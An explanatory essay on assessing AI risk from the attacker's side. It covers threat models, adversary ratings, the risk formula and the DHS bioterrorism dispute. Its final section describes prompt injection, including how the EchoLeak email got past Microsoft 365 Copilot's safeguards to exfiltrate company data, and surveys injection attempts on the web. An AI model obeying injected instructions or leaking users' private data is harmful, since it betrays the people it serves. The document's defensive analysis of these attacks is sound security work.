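# How adversaries exploit AI systems, and why AI risk assessment needs the attacker's side

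## Adversaries, threat models and the parts of an AI system

AI risk assessment means identifying how an AI system could cause or suffer harm, and estimating how likely and how bad that harm would be. Part of it deals with accidents, such as a model giving wrong medical advice, a server failing or an engineer deleting the wrong file. The rest deals with adversaries, or attackers, which are people or organisations that deliberately try to make a system fail, leak information or serve their own ends. Attackers target AI models and the software, data and companies behind them, usually for money, intelligence or an advantage over a rival.

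### Accidents and attacks

An accident and an attack can look identical from the outside. The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), which the US standards agency NIST wrote for federal computer systems, gives the example of a server that goes offline. Users lose the same service whether the cause is hostile traffic, a malicious administrator, an administrator's honest mistake, a hardware fault or a power cut.

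Replacing a faulty disk ends the problem, but a blocked attacker may come back by another route. NIST calls this threat shifting. Adversaries who notice a safeguard may wait, pick a softer target, put in more resources or change their method. The US Department of Homeland Security, or DHS (2010), makes the same distinction in its risk lexicon between adaptive risks, which come from people who can react to protective measures, and non-adaptive ones such as tornadoes. For AI, an adaptive attacker is one who studies the defence and changes the attack to suit.

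*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) gives an example from cryptography in which Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line. She attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message, and Bob recomputes it to see whether noise has corrupted anything. If Eve alters the message and computes a new checksum to match, Bob won't notice. To detect Eve's change, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key. An assessor who tested the checksum only against random noise, however thoroughly, would not learn that Eve could defeat it.

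Lin and colleagues use this difference of intent to define AI safety as a system's ability to avoid unintended harm, and AI security as its ability to withstand deliberate attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. A self-driving car can be safe in ordinary traffic but open to remote hacking, and a biased medical model can be unsafe even if it is well guarded against data theft. Poor security can also make a system unsafe, since a hijacked car may crash.

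Some sources use "safety" more broadly. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide that originated at Japan's AI Safety Institute, treats security as a subset of safety, and the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* also counts malicious use as a safety matter. The choice of label matters little, but the narrower usage is more convenient for following attacks because it keeps attention on the attacker.

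### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers classify damage by the property an attacker violates. Confidentiality means that information reaches only the people entitled to it. Integrity means that data and behaviour stay as the owner intended, and availability means that legitimate users can access the system when they need it.

Confidentiality, integrity and availability all apply to AI. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes attackers who use only a model's answers to their queries to infer whether a particular record was in its training data. If the records are medical, that is a serious breach of confidentiality. The well-known attack on integrity is a stop sign altered so that a vision model reads it as a speed limit sign. An attacker can also reduce availability by sending inputs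 that take the model unusual amounts of time and energy to process, which delays other users.

Generative AI doesn't quite fit the scheme, so Vassilev and colleagues add a category for misuse, where the attacker gets around a model's restrictions to obtain help that the developer meant it to refuse. This can happen without any information leaking or the service slowing down.

### What an attacker could want from each part

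A deployed AI system includes more than a model. It starts with training data, the text, images or records from which the model learns. An attacker might want to read this data, if it is private or commercially valuable, or add to it. Data poisoning means planting material in training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Developers of large models take much of their data from the public internet, where anyone can publish, so a poisoner may not have to break into anything. Kiribuchi and colleagues also assume in their model of an AI system that data from daily operation flows back into further training, which gives an ordinary user some influence over the next version.

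Training produces the model weights, the learned numbers that encode a model's abilities. Anyone with a copy can run the model, so a thief gets the result of the training without paying for it and can use the model where the developer can't monitor it. An attacker who can alter the weights can plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger.

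An AI system also includes the software that loads the model, serves it to users and connects it to everything else. Attackers mostly want the same things from this software that they want from any company: passwords, access keys, computing power and a foothold from which to reach other machines. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the hosting platform to traditional cybersecurity catalogues. That is a sensible way to divide the literature, but a risk assessment that does the same will be incomplete, because an attacker can steal the model's weights through a badly configured server as well as through an AI-specific attack.

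Users reach the model through an interface, either a chat window or an API, which lets other programs send requests. An attacker at the interface may look like an ordinary customer and may even pay for access. Some attackers want answers that the model should refuse to give. Others want answers in bulk for distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers often use distillation legitimately on their own models, but a competitor can use it to copy a model's abilities without access to its weights.

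Finally, many systems let a model search files, read email, browse the web or operate other programs. This makes them vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker places text where a language model will read it and the model treats it as an instruction. The attacker can then exploit whatever the model can access on its user's behalf. This doesn't require an account on the system, only a way to get text to the model, and a web page or an email may be enough. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) therefore recommends that testers record what an adversary can influence (prompts, uploaded files, logs, outside web pages) as carefully as they record network access and privileges.

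### Threat models

NIST's glossary defines a system's *attack surface* as the set of points on its boundary where an attacker can try to get in, have an effect or take data out. A chatbot with no tools has a fairly small attack surface. Connecting the same model to a mailbox enlarges it, because anyone who knows the address can then send the model input.

A trust boundary is a point in a system where data or requests pass from a less trusted source to a more trusted part. A bank's login page is one example. The boundary is harder to enforce in an AI assistant because the model receives both a stranger's email and the owner's request as text and has to tell them apart.

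Other boundaries lie between a company and its suppliers. The AI supply chain is the data, models, software packages, services and hardware that an AI system depends on from other parties. A company that downloads a model and adapts it makes an outsider's work a central part of its own system, usually with no way to tell from the weights how the model will behave.

A threat model is a written statement of who might attack, what they want, what they know and can do, and what the defender is protecting. NIST's *threat modeling* entry describes the activity as a form of risk assessment that covers both the attack and the defence. For an assistant that answers customer emails, a simple threat model might describe a fraudster who wants other customers' details, has no inside access, knows only what the public knows, and can send any number of emails. Writing this down lets people question each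 assumption. For example, the fraudster might know which AI model the company uses, or could pay someone in the support team.

Without such a statement, test results mean very little. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that works in the physical world, makes this point about attack success rates. Suppose one attack on a model works nine times in ten but requires a copy of the weights, while another works once in ten and requires only an email. Most companies should worry more about the second. The survey adds that attackers' objectives also differ, so a success rate for making a robot fail at its task cannot be compared directly with one for steering it along a path the attacker chose.

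Researchers disagree about how much of the attacker a threat model should include. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) classifies adversaries by position, knowledge, goal and persistence. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) uses only position: someone in the supply chain, someone at the interface, or an insider with access to data. It expressly leaves out intent, the frequency of attempts and strategic adaptation. This is reasonable because an auditor can check which controls a company has in place but not what a stranger is planning. However, the resulting scores show only whether someone in a given position could succeed, not whether anyone will try, and the paper warns against reading them as probabilities.

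### How NIST rates an adversary

Assessors using NIST's 2012 guide consider the attacker's plans. The guide sorts the sources of threat into adversarial, accidental, structural (failing equipment or software) and environmental (fires, floods, power failures). Assessors rate adversaries on three characteristics: capability (what the attacker is able to do), intent (what they want to do) and targeting (how closely they focus on a particular victim). They rate the other sources only on the range of effects. Each scale has five levels.

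| Characteristic | Very low | Very high |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Very limited resources, expertise and opportunities | Great expertise and resources; can create openings for continuous, coordinated attacks |
| Intent | To disrupt, deface or take over computer resources, without caring about detection | To cripple or destroy a core function from inside the victim's systems |
| Targeting | Perhaps no particular victim in mind | Persistent focus on one organisation, including its staff, suppliers and partners |
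| Range of effects (accidents and failures only) | Few if any computer resources, none of them critical | Almost all computer resources |

Assessors also estimate likelihood differently for accidents and attacks. For an accident, they look at historical evidence and other data. For an attack, NIST has them use intent, capability and targeting to judge how likely someone is to start it, then judge how likely it is to do harm once started, and combine the two. The guide prescribes no formula for combining them, so two careful assessors can reach different estimates.

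An adversary at the "high" level of the intent scale wants to damage an important function, or merely to be in a position to do so later, and takes great care to avoid detection in the meantime. Five years without visible trouble is therefore much weaker evidence that a network is free of such an adversary than that a disk is reliable.

### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

The best-known way of putting the pieces together comes from work on terrorism. In a monograph on how to share out US homeland security grants, RAND, a US research organisation, defines

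risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence.

Threat is the probability that someone attacks a specific target in a specific way during a specific period. Vulnerability is the probability that the attack does damage, given that it happens. Consequence is the expected size of the damage, given that the attack succeeds. The product of the three is the expected loss, in lives or dollars, over the period.

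In RAND's account, a threat requires both intent and capability. A group that wants to steal a model's weights but doesn't know how is not yet a threat, nor is a skilled intruder with no interest in them. RAND illustrates vulnerability by comparing a hotel with a fortified military base. Even if a car bomber were equally likely to attack either, the bomb would be more likely to do serious damage at the hotel.

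The same term applies to natural hazards. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) illustrates it with the levees of New Orleans during Hurricane Katrina. In some places the water rose higher than the levees were designed for. In others the levees collapsed at lower water levels because the soil beneath them was weaker than the engineers had expected. An attacker would look for weak soil like this, whereas a storm hits it only by chance.

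In an example using numbers from the DHS lexicon, a facility has a 5% chance of an attempted attack. Guards fail to stop an attack 10% of the time and security equipment fails 30% of the time, independently, so the vulnerability is 0.1 × 0.3, or 3%. The chance of a successful attack is then 0.05 × 0.03, or 0.15%. If a successful attack would cost $10 million (a figure added here for illustration), the risk is $15,000. DHS also gives the facility a 20% chance of a natural disaster, so the total chance of damage is 20.12%, only 0.12 percentage points higher than without the attacker.

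Records of past storms can support the 20%, but the 5% is somebody's judgement about other people's plans. RAND considers threat probably the greatest source of uncertainty in the calculation, and critics of the formula deny that an intelligent opponent's choice is a fixed probability at all. Nevertheless, *Danger Zone*, a review by West Point's Combating Terrorism Center of more than 60 articles and reports on terrorism risk, finds that the field still defines risk by these three factors.

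The formula's most useful lesson for AI may be that a dangerous capability is only one part of risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) argues that the capabilities of models that could help attackers are sources of risk, but that the risk itself also depends on how threat actors behave and how vulnerable real systems are. Testing what a model can do therefore leaves most of the formula's factors unmeasured.

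### Who attacks, and what to ask

Criminals mostly want money. They sell stolen data, extort the owner or resell access and computing power. They don't need a particular victim, so they tend to choose the easiest target. Competitors want the weights, the training methods or enough of a model's outputs to imitate it. States want intelligence and military or industrial advantage, and sometimes the means to disrupt something years later, and they can wait. Activists want to expose or obstruct what they object to and, unlike spies, often want their success to be public.

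Insiders are hard to place in this list, because "insider" describes access more than motive. An employee may act out of greed, grievance or conviction, or because a state or criminal group has paid or threatened them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds a newer possibility, in which an attacker gains influence over an AI agent already working inside the company and uses it much like a corrupt employee.

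We can ask the same questions about any incident or experiment. Who was the attacker or, if researchers staged the attack, who else could have carried it out? Why would they do it? What access did they start with? How much money, skill and time did the attack take? What would an assessment that ignored the attacker have missed?

The first question is often the hardest to answer from public evidence, since attackers hide and victims do not always publish what they know. The access and resources an attack required are usually easier to establish, and they help narrow down who could have carried it out. An attack that needs only an email address and an afternoon is open to nearly everyone on the list above. Any attack looks obvious once someone has explained it, so a fair answer to the last question depends on whether a person who had asked the other questions beforehand, with the information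 available at the time, would have looked in the right place.

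## Why fixed probabilities mislead: the US bioterrorism assessment

Critics who deny that an attacker's choice has a fixed probability made their fullest case in a dispute over bioterrorism. In 2004 a presidential directive told the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess biological threats every two years as a guide to defence spending. DHS completed its first assessment in 2006 and asked the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, to review the method. The council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment: A Call for Change* (2008) advised the government not to base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected it. The argument is mostly about how to calculate a risk when the danger comes from someone who makes plans, and little of it depends on biology.

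### How the 2006 assessment worked

DHS used probabilistic risk assessment, a method with roots in the study of nuclear reactor accidents. The analyst draws an event tree, a diagram that branches wherever events could go more than one way. In a reactor, a pipe might hold or burst, and if it bursts, a backup pump might start or fail. The analyst assigns each branch a probability, given the events before it. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that scenario, and multiplying the result by the damage gives the scenario's contribution to the expected loss.

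The bioterrorism tree had 17 stages, from how often a group attacks, through its choice of target and disease agent, to whether the authorities detect the attack. According to the National Research Council, DHS assigned probabilities from experts to every stage, including those where somebody makes a decision. A typical scenario had a probability of about one in ten billion and would kill tens of thousands of people, so it added a few millionths of a death to the expected death toll. DHS added up the expected deaths across scenarios for each of 28 agents and ranked the agents by the result.

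Five members of the committee thought that these tiny numbers hid the danger. In *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008) imagine experts applying the method before September 2001. The experts would have given low probabilities to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center as its target and airliners as its weapon, and multiplying them would have made the attack look insignificant. This is the weaker of their arguments, because any scenario is improbable if described in enough detail, and a sound assessment adds up the scenarios before judging the total. Their stronger argument is that terrorists choose whatever targets best serve their purpose, within the limits they think they face, rather than choosing at random.

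### What the review asked for

The National Research Council committee's main demand was that DHS calculate the probability of an attacker's choice instead of taking it as an input. It wanted DHS to model terrorists as intelligent adversaries who watch US preparations and pursue their own objectives as effectively as they can. It also described a test that the 2006 method fails. If scientists learn that one agent is far more harmful than anyone thought, the expected deaths from an attack with that agent go up, but the probability that a terrorist chooses it stays the same because experts have already fixed it.

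The committee also objected that DHS had divided all its results by an undisclosed constant, so that the average risks of the 28 agents summed to one. In the committee's example, cheap detectors and fast quarantine cut the expected harm from every agent to a third, but the published figures stay the same. Officials could therefore see which agent ranked highest but not whether a defence was worth its cost. The committee asked DHS to report the actual probabilities and losses, simplify the tree, document its data and build a tool that officials could rerun with new assumptions.

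The assessment also contained clear mathematical errors. If each further attack succeeds with probability 0.9, and the first failure ends the series, a group that has succeeded once can expect ten successes in all. DHS's formula gave about 1.25, and its contractor's attempted correction gave 91. The committee wanted DHS to drop repeated attacks from the tree, because even the right formula works only if nothing changes after an attack. The committee thought that every probability in the tree would change, judging by what the US did after September 2001.

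The Department of Homeland Security (DHS, 2008) alleged that a draft of the review contained scientific and factual errors. It publicly promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations. DHS was by then preparing the 2008 edition of its assessment, and Parnell and colleagues judged that none of the changes in it answered the committee's criticisms.

### The argument, premise by premise

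The case for modelling attackers' choices goes as follows.

1. Attackers choose targets and methods to get what they want.
2. They can see at least some of the defences before they choose.
3. The probability of each attack therefore depends on the defences.
4. A defence is worth the expected loss without it minus the expected loss with it.
5. An estimate that uses the same attack probabilities in both cases will therefore misstate what the defence is worth, whether the probabilities come from experts or from past frequencies.

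The claim that attackers choose assumes only that they prefer what works, not that they are brilliant. The National Research Council gives the example of terrorists switching from hijacking planes to bombing them once hijacking becomes harder. It also cites the 1988 bombing of Pan Am Flight 103. In its account, the bomb entered the airline network in a bag checked in at Malta, where security was minimal, and neither Frankfurt nor London inspected the bag because each assumed that the airport of origin had.

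It is less certain that attackers see the defences. The committee assumed that large investments are impossible to hide, and said that anyone could quickly profile some DHS programmes from the web and the press. It accepted that the government might conceal how well it could limit the damage after an attack. The conclusion also doesn't hold for a defence that leaves the attacker's best option unchanged, because such a defence doesn't shift any probabilities.

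### A worked example with two targets

Suppose an attack on target A would cause 100 units of damage and an attack on target B would cause 60. Exactly one attack is certain to come. Experts assign a probability of 0.8 to an attack on A and 0.2 to an attack on B, and the defender can fully protect only one target.

With fixed odds, the expected loss before any protection is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 60 = 92. Protecting A removes the first term and leaves 12, so the protection appears to be worth 80.

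Now suppose the attacker looks at the defences and picks the target where an attack would do the most damage. With no protection, the attacker picks A, and the loss is 100. Once the defender protects A, the attacker picks B, and the loss is 60. Protecting A therefore reduces the loss by 40, half the reduction calculated with fixed odds. The table also includes two other ways to spend the same money.

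| Defence | Expected loss, fixed odds | Apparent benefit | Loss, attacker who adapts | True benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | | 100 | |
| Protect A completely | 12 | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| Protect B completely | 80 | 12 | 100 | 0 |
| Halve the loss at both | 46 | 46 | 50 | 50 |

If the defender can only choose which target to protect completely, A is the better choice under both methods, and the error affects only how much the protection seems to be worth. A defender who paid 70 for it would expect to come out ahead but would lose 30. If the defender can also choose to halve the loss at both targets, protecting A still looks much better under fixed odds, but halving both losses is better against an attacker who adapts.

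Fixed probabilities also understate the danger before anyone builds a defence, giving 92 instead of 100, because an average over an attacker's options can never exceed the worst of them. Gregory Parnell, a committee member, said in Newswise's *Risk Analysts Propose New Ways to Assess Terrorist Risk* that treating adversaries' decisions as chance events can change the ranking of risks and may underestimate them.

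The example depends heavily on what the attacker can see. If the defender protects A in secret, the attacker still attacks A and does no damage, so the same protection is worth 100. That advantage probably lasts for only one attack.

### Cox's criticism of the formula

Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, objected, among other things, that the formula's three factors can be correlated and that ignoring the correlations can reverse a ranking. Brown and Cox (2011) restated this objection in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*.

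Suppose guards are absent from site X half the time, and the attacker strikes only when they are away and then always succeeds. The chance of a successful attack is 0.5, but someone who separately estimates an average threat of 0.5 and an average vulnerability of 0.5, then multiplies them, will get 0.25. Site Y has a constant threat of 0.6 and a constant vulnerability of 0.6, which gives 0.36. If the two sites are equally valuable, someone using this method would put money into protecting Y, although X is in more danger.

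Under RAND's definition of vulnerability, which counts only attacks that happen, site X has a vulnerability of 1 and the formula gives the right answer. However, whoever assigns that value has to know how the attacker times the attack. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, describe an attacker who waits until the chance of success reaches some threshold. Patient attackers set the threshold high, strike rarely and usually succeed. A target's "vulnerability" therefore depends partly on the attacker's patience, which the formula does not include.

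Historical data may not help, as another of their invented examples shows. A defender has records of about 2,100 attacks of two types and has the resources to strengthen the defences against only one.

| Share of attacks that succeeded | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |
| Skilled attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Unskilled attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

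Type B is easier than type A for skilled and unskilled attackers alike. The overall figures make type A look four times as dangerous only because mostly unskilled people have tried type B. If the defender protects better against type A, skilled attackers will move to type B, where they succeed nearly twice as often. The overall figures reflect which attackers chose each type in the past, and a new defence would change those choices. Real records also omit attacks that nobody detected.

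Brown and Cox also quote an evaluation of a crisis warning system built for DARPA, the US military's research agency. The system's developers found that they could nearly reach their accuracy targets with a naive model based largely on whether there had been conflict in the previous period. Such a model scores well because most places stay as they were, but it misses every new outbreak of conflict.

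### The defence of probabilistic analysis

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) answered the committee in *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk*. They agreed that terrorists may adapt to defences, called this a major challenge, and suggested adding game theory and other tools. But they held that all probabilities depend on what we currently know, for terrorism just as for floods or reactors, and that expected loss is therefore a useful first indicator of the risk.

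Much of this is right. If an expert who thinks that protecting A will divert the attacker to B is asked for the probabilities again with A protected, she will answer 0 for A and 1 for B, and the ordinary calculation will give the correct loss of 60. The mistake in the two-target example was using the same probabilities before and after A was protected. *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection* (McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy, 2007) had already proposed a method that keeps the three factors but lets the threat to each target change as its owner improves security.

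This requires experts to estimate a great many probabilities. The National Research Council counted at least 5,448 distinct probabilities per agent in the full DHS tree. Comparing ten possible defences could mean going through every probability ten times.

Brown and Cox raise a harder problem, which is that the attacker may know things the experts don't. In their example, an attacker can carry out only one of two plans. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B a 60% chance, and a success would kill a million people. The defender can cut the deaths to 100,000 for one plan, or to 200,000 for both. Since B is more likely to succeed, a conventional analysis predicts B and recommends defending only against it. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work. He then uses B if it would, which has a 60% chance, and A if it wouldn't. Defending only against B saves 0.6 ×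 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average, while defending against both saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000.

The experts in this example judge both plans correctly, but they mispredict the attacker's decision because they rely on their own information and he acts on his. An attacker who sees their predictions can make them even less accurate. Brown and Cox imagine one who reads a ranking of five attacks by likelihood. He avoids the top two because the defender has prepared for them and the bottom two because they probably won't work. He carries out the middle one, so the attacks ranked most likely have no chance of happening.

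Ezell replied that intelligence analysts obviously do consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't prove that the critics' methods would work on real problems. Brown and Cox answered that nobody can consider knowledge they lack, and that one small counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. They are right about the logic, but showing that one method can fail doesn't show that another would work on real problems. The committee itself wrote that perhaps none of its alternatives would be adequate alone.

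Brown and Cox also cite Philip Tetlock's research on political forecasting, which they say found experts slightly less useful than random guesses. If experts are that bad at forecasting, models of attackers' goals will be less reliable too, because someone has to judge what those goals are.

### Adversarial risk analysis

The committee proposed three kinds of model to replace the fixed probabilities. The simplest keeps the event tree but turns each of the attacker's branches into a decision, so that the attacker always takes the branch with the highest expected damage. The second has three moves: the defender invests, the attacker sees the investments and picks the most damaging attack, and the defender then limits the damage with the resources those investments provided. The model searches for the investments that minimize the most damage the attacker can do. The third applies game theory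 to many randomly drawn estimates of the losses and counts how often each decision is best.

Standard game theory assumes full and common knowledge, meaning that each side knows the other's aims and options, knows that the other knows its own, and so on. Terrorists and governments do not know this much about each other, and *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling* (Rios, Rios Insua and Banks, 2009) calls the assumption unrealistic.

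Rios Insua, Rios and Banks, who had served on the committee, proposed a compromise in *Adversarial Risk Analysis* (2009) that combines game theory with statistical risk analysis. Banks, Gallego and colleagues explain the procedure in a later overview, *Adversarial risk analysis* (2020). The analyst writes down what she believes about the opponent's goals, capabilities, expectations and reasoning, using probabilities wherever she is unsure. She then works through the decision from his side. Because her beliefs about him are uncertain, this gives her a probability for each of his possible actions, which she uses to choose her own. The attacker's choice still has a probability, as Ezell and colleagues wanted, but that probability is calculated from the analysis and changes with the defence, as the committee wanted.

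In the two-target example, let *p* be the defender's probability that the attacker will study the defences and pick the most damaging target. Otherwise, the attacker follows the old odds of 0.8 and 0.2. Protecting A is then worth 80 − 40*p*, and halving the loss at both targets is worth 46 + 4*p*. The two are equal when *p* is about 0.77, so the defender should protect A if *p* is lower and spread the money across both targets if it is higher.

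The value of *p* is still an expert's judgement, but the method shows how much that judgement affects the choice of defence. Two advisers who put *p* at 0.3 and 0.6 can stop arguing, because they would buy the same defence. The attacker may also be modelling the defender, and it is still difficult to decide how many rounds of this to include. Rios Insua, Couce-Vieira and colleagues (2019) later extended the method from terrorism to computer security in *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity*.

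### Intent or the worst case

A more radical response is to stop trying to judge attackers' intent, and instead work out what they could do and prepare for the worst of it. Nobody can reliably know what strangers plan to do, and past catastrophic attacks offer little guidance. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, studied rare terrorist events for the Defense Department and described the historical record as sparse or non-existent.

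Brown and Cox recommend listing the attack probabilities that are consistent with what the defender knows, then choosing the defence with the least bad worst case across that list. In their example with two attack plans, A and B, the list covers an attacker who can't investigate either plan, one who can investigate only B, and one who can investigate both and prefers A if both would work. Using their figures, defending only against B could leave an expected loss of up to 342,000 lives, compared with at most 144,000 if the defence is split between the two plans.

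The committee called its own three-move model very conservative and said that good management requires protecting against the worst possible attacks. It added that if the attacker wants something other than maximum damage, the defender does better than the model predicts. The worst case is therefore a safe upper limit on the damage, but defenders who plan for it may spend heavily on protection against attacks that nobody wants to carry out. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that the DHS assessments concentrated on vulnerabilities and high-consequence scenarios and gave little weight to what is known about adversaries' intent and capability. As a result, it thought, they did not show how much to worry about bioterrorism compared with other threats, such as natural epidemics.

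Limited budgets make it hard to avoid asking what attackers intend. As Parnell and colleagues say, nobody can fully protect every target against every threat, so someone has to set priorities. A worst-case method can rank attacks, as the two-target example shows, but only those the analyst has included. An unlimited attacker could defeat any defence, so the analyst has to exclude some attackers, which means judging who might attack and with what resources.

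Worst-case methods also can't show how much to spend in total. The two-target example assumed that one attack was certain, and the committee wanted DHS to remove the frequency of attacks from its tree. That works for dividing a fixed budget between defences against terrorism, but choosing between those defences and other spending requires an estimate of how likely an attack is. If the chance of any attack this year is 1%, protecting A is worth 0.4 this year instead of 40, and a sprinkler system that prevents an expected fire loss of 0.5 is the better buy. Assessment tools that leave out intent can't be used to make this comparison.

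## Instructions hidden in an email: the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Unlike bioterrorism analysts, who have very few attacks to study, researchers who study prompt injection have found thousands of attempts on the public web, although hardly any did known harm. The best-documented prompt injection flaw is EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's email and files. An outsider could have used the flaw to steal company data by sending a single email.

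### Why a model follows a stranger's instructions

Suppose a company builds an assistant that summarises incoming email. The software combines the developer's instructions with the emails and passes them to the model as one text. The model responds by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) and adding it to the text. It has no separate channel for instructions, so if an email contains a sentence worded like an instruction, the model may follow it.

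In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, NCSC technical director David C compares this with SQL injection, a much older attack on websites. SQL is a language for querying databases. A badly written website copies whatever a visitor types into an SQL command, so the visitor can type a command of their own and the database will run it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's text, so the database never treats the text as a command.

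Nobody has found an equivalent for language models. Developers can train a model to give their own instructions priority, or mark which parts of the text are untrusted, but the model still processes all the text in the same way. These measures make the model less likely to follow untrusted instructions, but they don't rule it out. David C therefore thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never have a complete fix.

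In David C's example, a recruiter's software asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate with no access to the software hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. David C recommends thinking of the model as a confused deputy, a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges for the outsider's benefit. In this case, the privilege is adding names to the interview list, which the candidate can't do directly.

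### What EchoLeak made possible

The security company Aim Security found EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. According to Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak*, an attacker with no account on the victim's systems could have extracted data by sending one crafted email. The victim would not have had to click on anything.

The attack depended on several trust boundaries failing together. The attacker's email entered the company from outside, as legitimate emails do. When Copilot answers a question, it first searches the user's email and files for relevant material and adds it to the model's input, so a stranger's email could end up alongside confidential documents. The attack could then send information from those documents to a server outside the company. Microsoft had safeguards against this, including a classifier meant to recognise injected instructions, but Reddy and Gujral report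 that the attack got past several of them in turn.

The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'*, describes the flaw as an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products. Each part is useful and fairly harmless alone. An assistant that reads strangers' emails but no private files has little to leak, and a stranger has no way to instruct an assistant that reads private files but nothing from outside.

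According to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), Aim withheld the details until Microsoft had dealt with the flaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* dates the finished patch to May 2025, about four months after Aim reported the flaw. Aim published its findings on 11 June. Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

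The public vulnerability database GCVE (2025) lists the flaw under its official identifier, CVE-2025-32711, with two severity scores out of ten. Microsoft gave it 9.3 (critical) and NIST gave it 7.5 (high). Both agree that an attack is simple, needs no privileges and requires nothing from the victim. They disagree partly because Microsoft, unlike NIST, treats the damage as crossing a trust boundary, from the flawed component into something with separate protection. In RAND's terms, both scores measure vulnerability and consequence but not threat.

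There is no public evidence of a real attack. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw. Three days after publication, the US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation. Microsoft runs the service, so it is best placed to know, but outsiders can't easily check. An attacker who had found the flaw before Aim did would have had good reason to keep it secret.

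In November 2026, GCVE's entry also included a score of 7.2% from EPSS, which estimates the chance that someone will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. The score was higher than those of 94% of flaws. But Microsoft had finished its patch 18 months earlier, so although somebody might still try the old attack, the score may do little to help a customer decide what to protect next.

### Who would have used it

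An attacker needed the victim's email address, which is often public, and a malicious email that worked. Writing that email took skill because the researchers had to get past several of Microsoft's safeguards. Once someone had a working email, though, sending it to other companies would have taken almost no effort. CISA rated the flaw as one that attackers could exploit automatically.

This makes a state intelligence service or a well-organised criminal group the most plausible first user. An intelligence service could read a ministry's correspondence, and criminals could threaten to publish a company's emails. A competitor might want the price of a rival's bid, but would more likely have to buy the attack than develop it. If the method had leaked before the fix, anyone with a motive and an email account could have used it.

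An assessor who asked what strangers could put in front of Copilot's model, and what the model could reach on the user's behalf, would have looked in the right place to find EchoLeak. An assessor interested only in accidents would have asked whether Copilot shows employees files they aren't entitled to see. Copilot could have passed that test despite the flaw, because the user whose assistant leaked the files might have had every right to read them. A security tester who started from stolen passwords could also have missed EchoLeak, since the attacker didn't need a password. Assessors had reason to consider this kind of attack before EchoLeak was found, because researchers had named prompt injection in 2022 and had already demonstrated this pattern of data theft elsewhere.

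### Injections on the public web

In the most careful count so far, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injection. Many pages contain such phrases only because they discuss the subject, so they reviewed the matches and found that fewer than half were real injections.

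Andrews (2026), in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, looked only at headers, the technical information that a web server sends with a page and visitors don't normally see. Nearly 8,000 sites sent headers aimed at AI agents, but only 30 of these were injection attempts. Her company, Signals Corps, sells security for AI agents. It also checked files that websites publish to guide language models.

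| Scan | Material searched | Injection attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts | 12,075, on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts |
| Andrews, headers | 217 million web responses | 30 |
| Signals Corps, guidance files | 113,457 sites | 2 |

A host is roughly a website. In the largest scan, about one host in 87,000 and about eight addresses in a million contained an injection. The scans aren't directly comparable, because a site that sends the same header with every page can count once or thousands of times. Still, an agent that visits ordinary websites will rarely encounter these attempts.

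Site operators themselves planted about 81% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found in Common Crawl. Another 18% were in third-party material such as job advertisements, and fewer than 2% were in users' comments. With two other sources added, their collection came to about 15,400 injections. Roughly 4,000 of these were meant to keep AI systems from using a site's content, 3,000 to identify AI visitors, and 1,500 to improve or damage somebody's reputation. Many of these site owners would probably say that they are defending themselves and that the AI company collecting their pages is the adversary.

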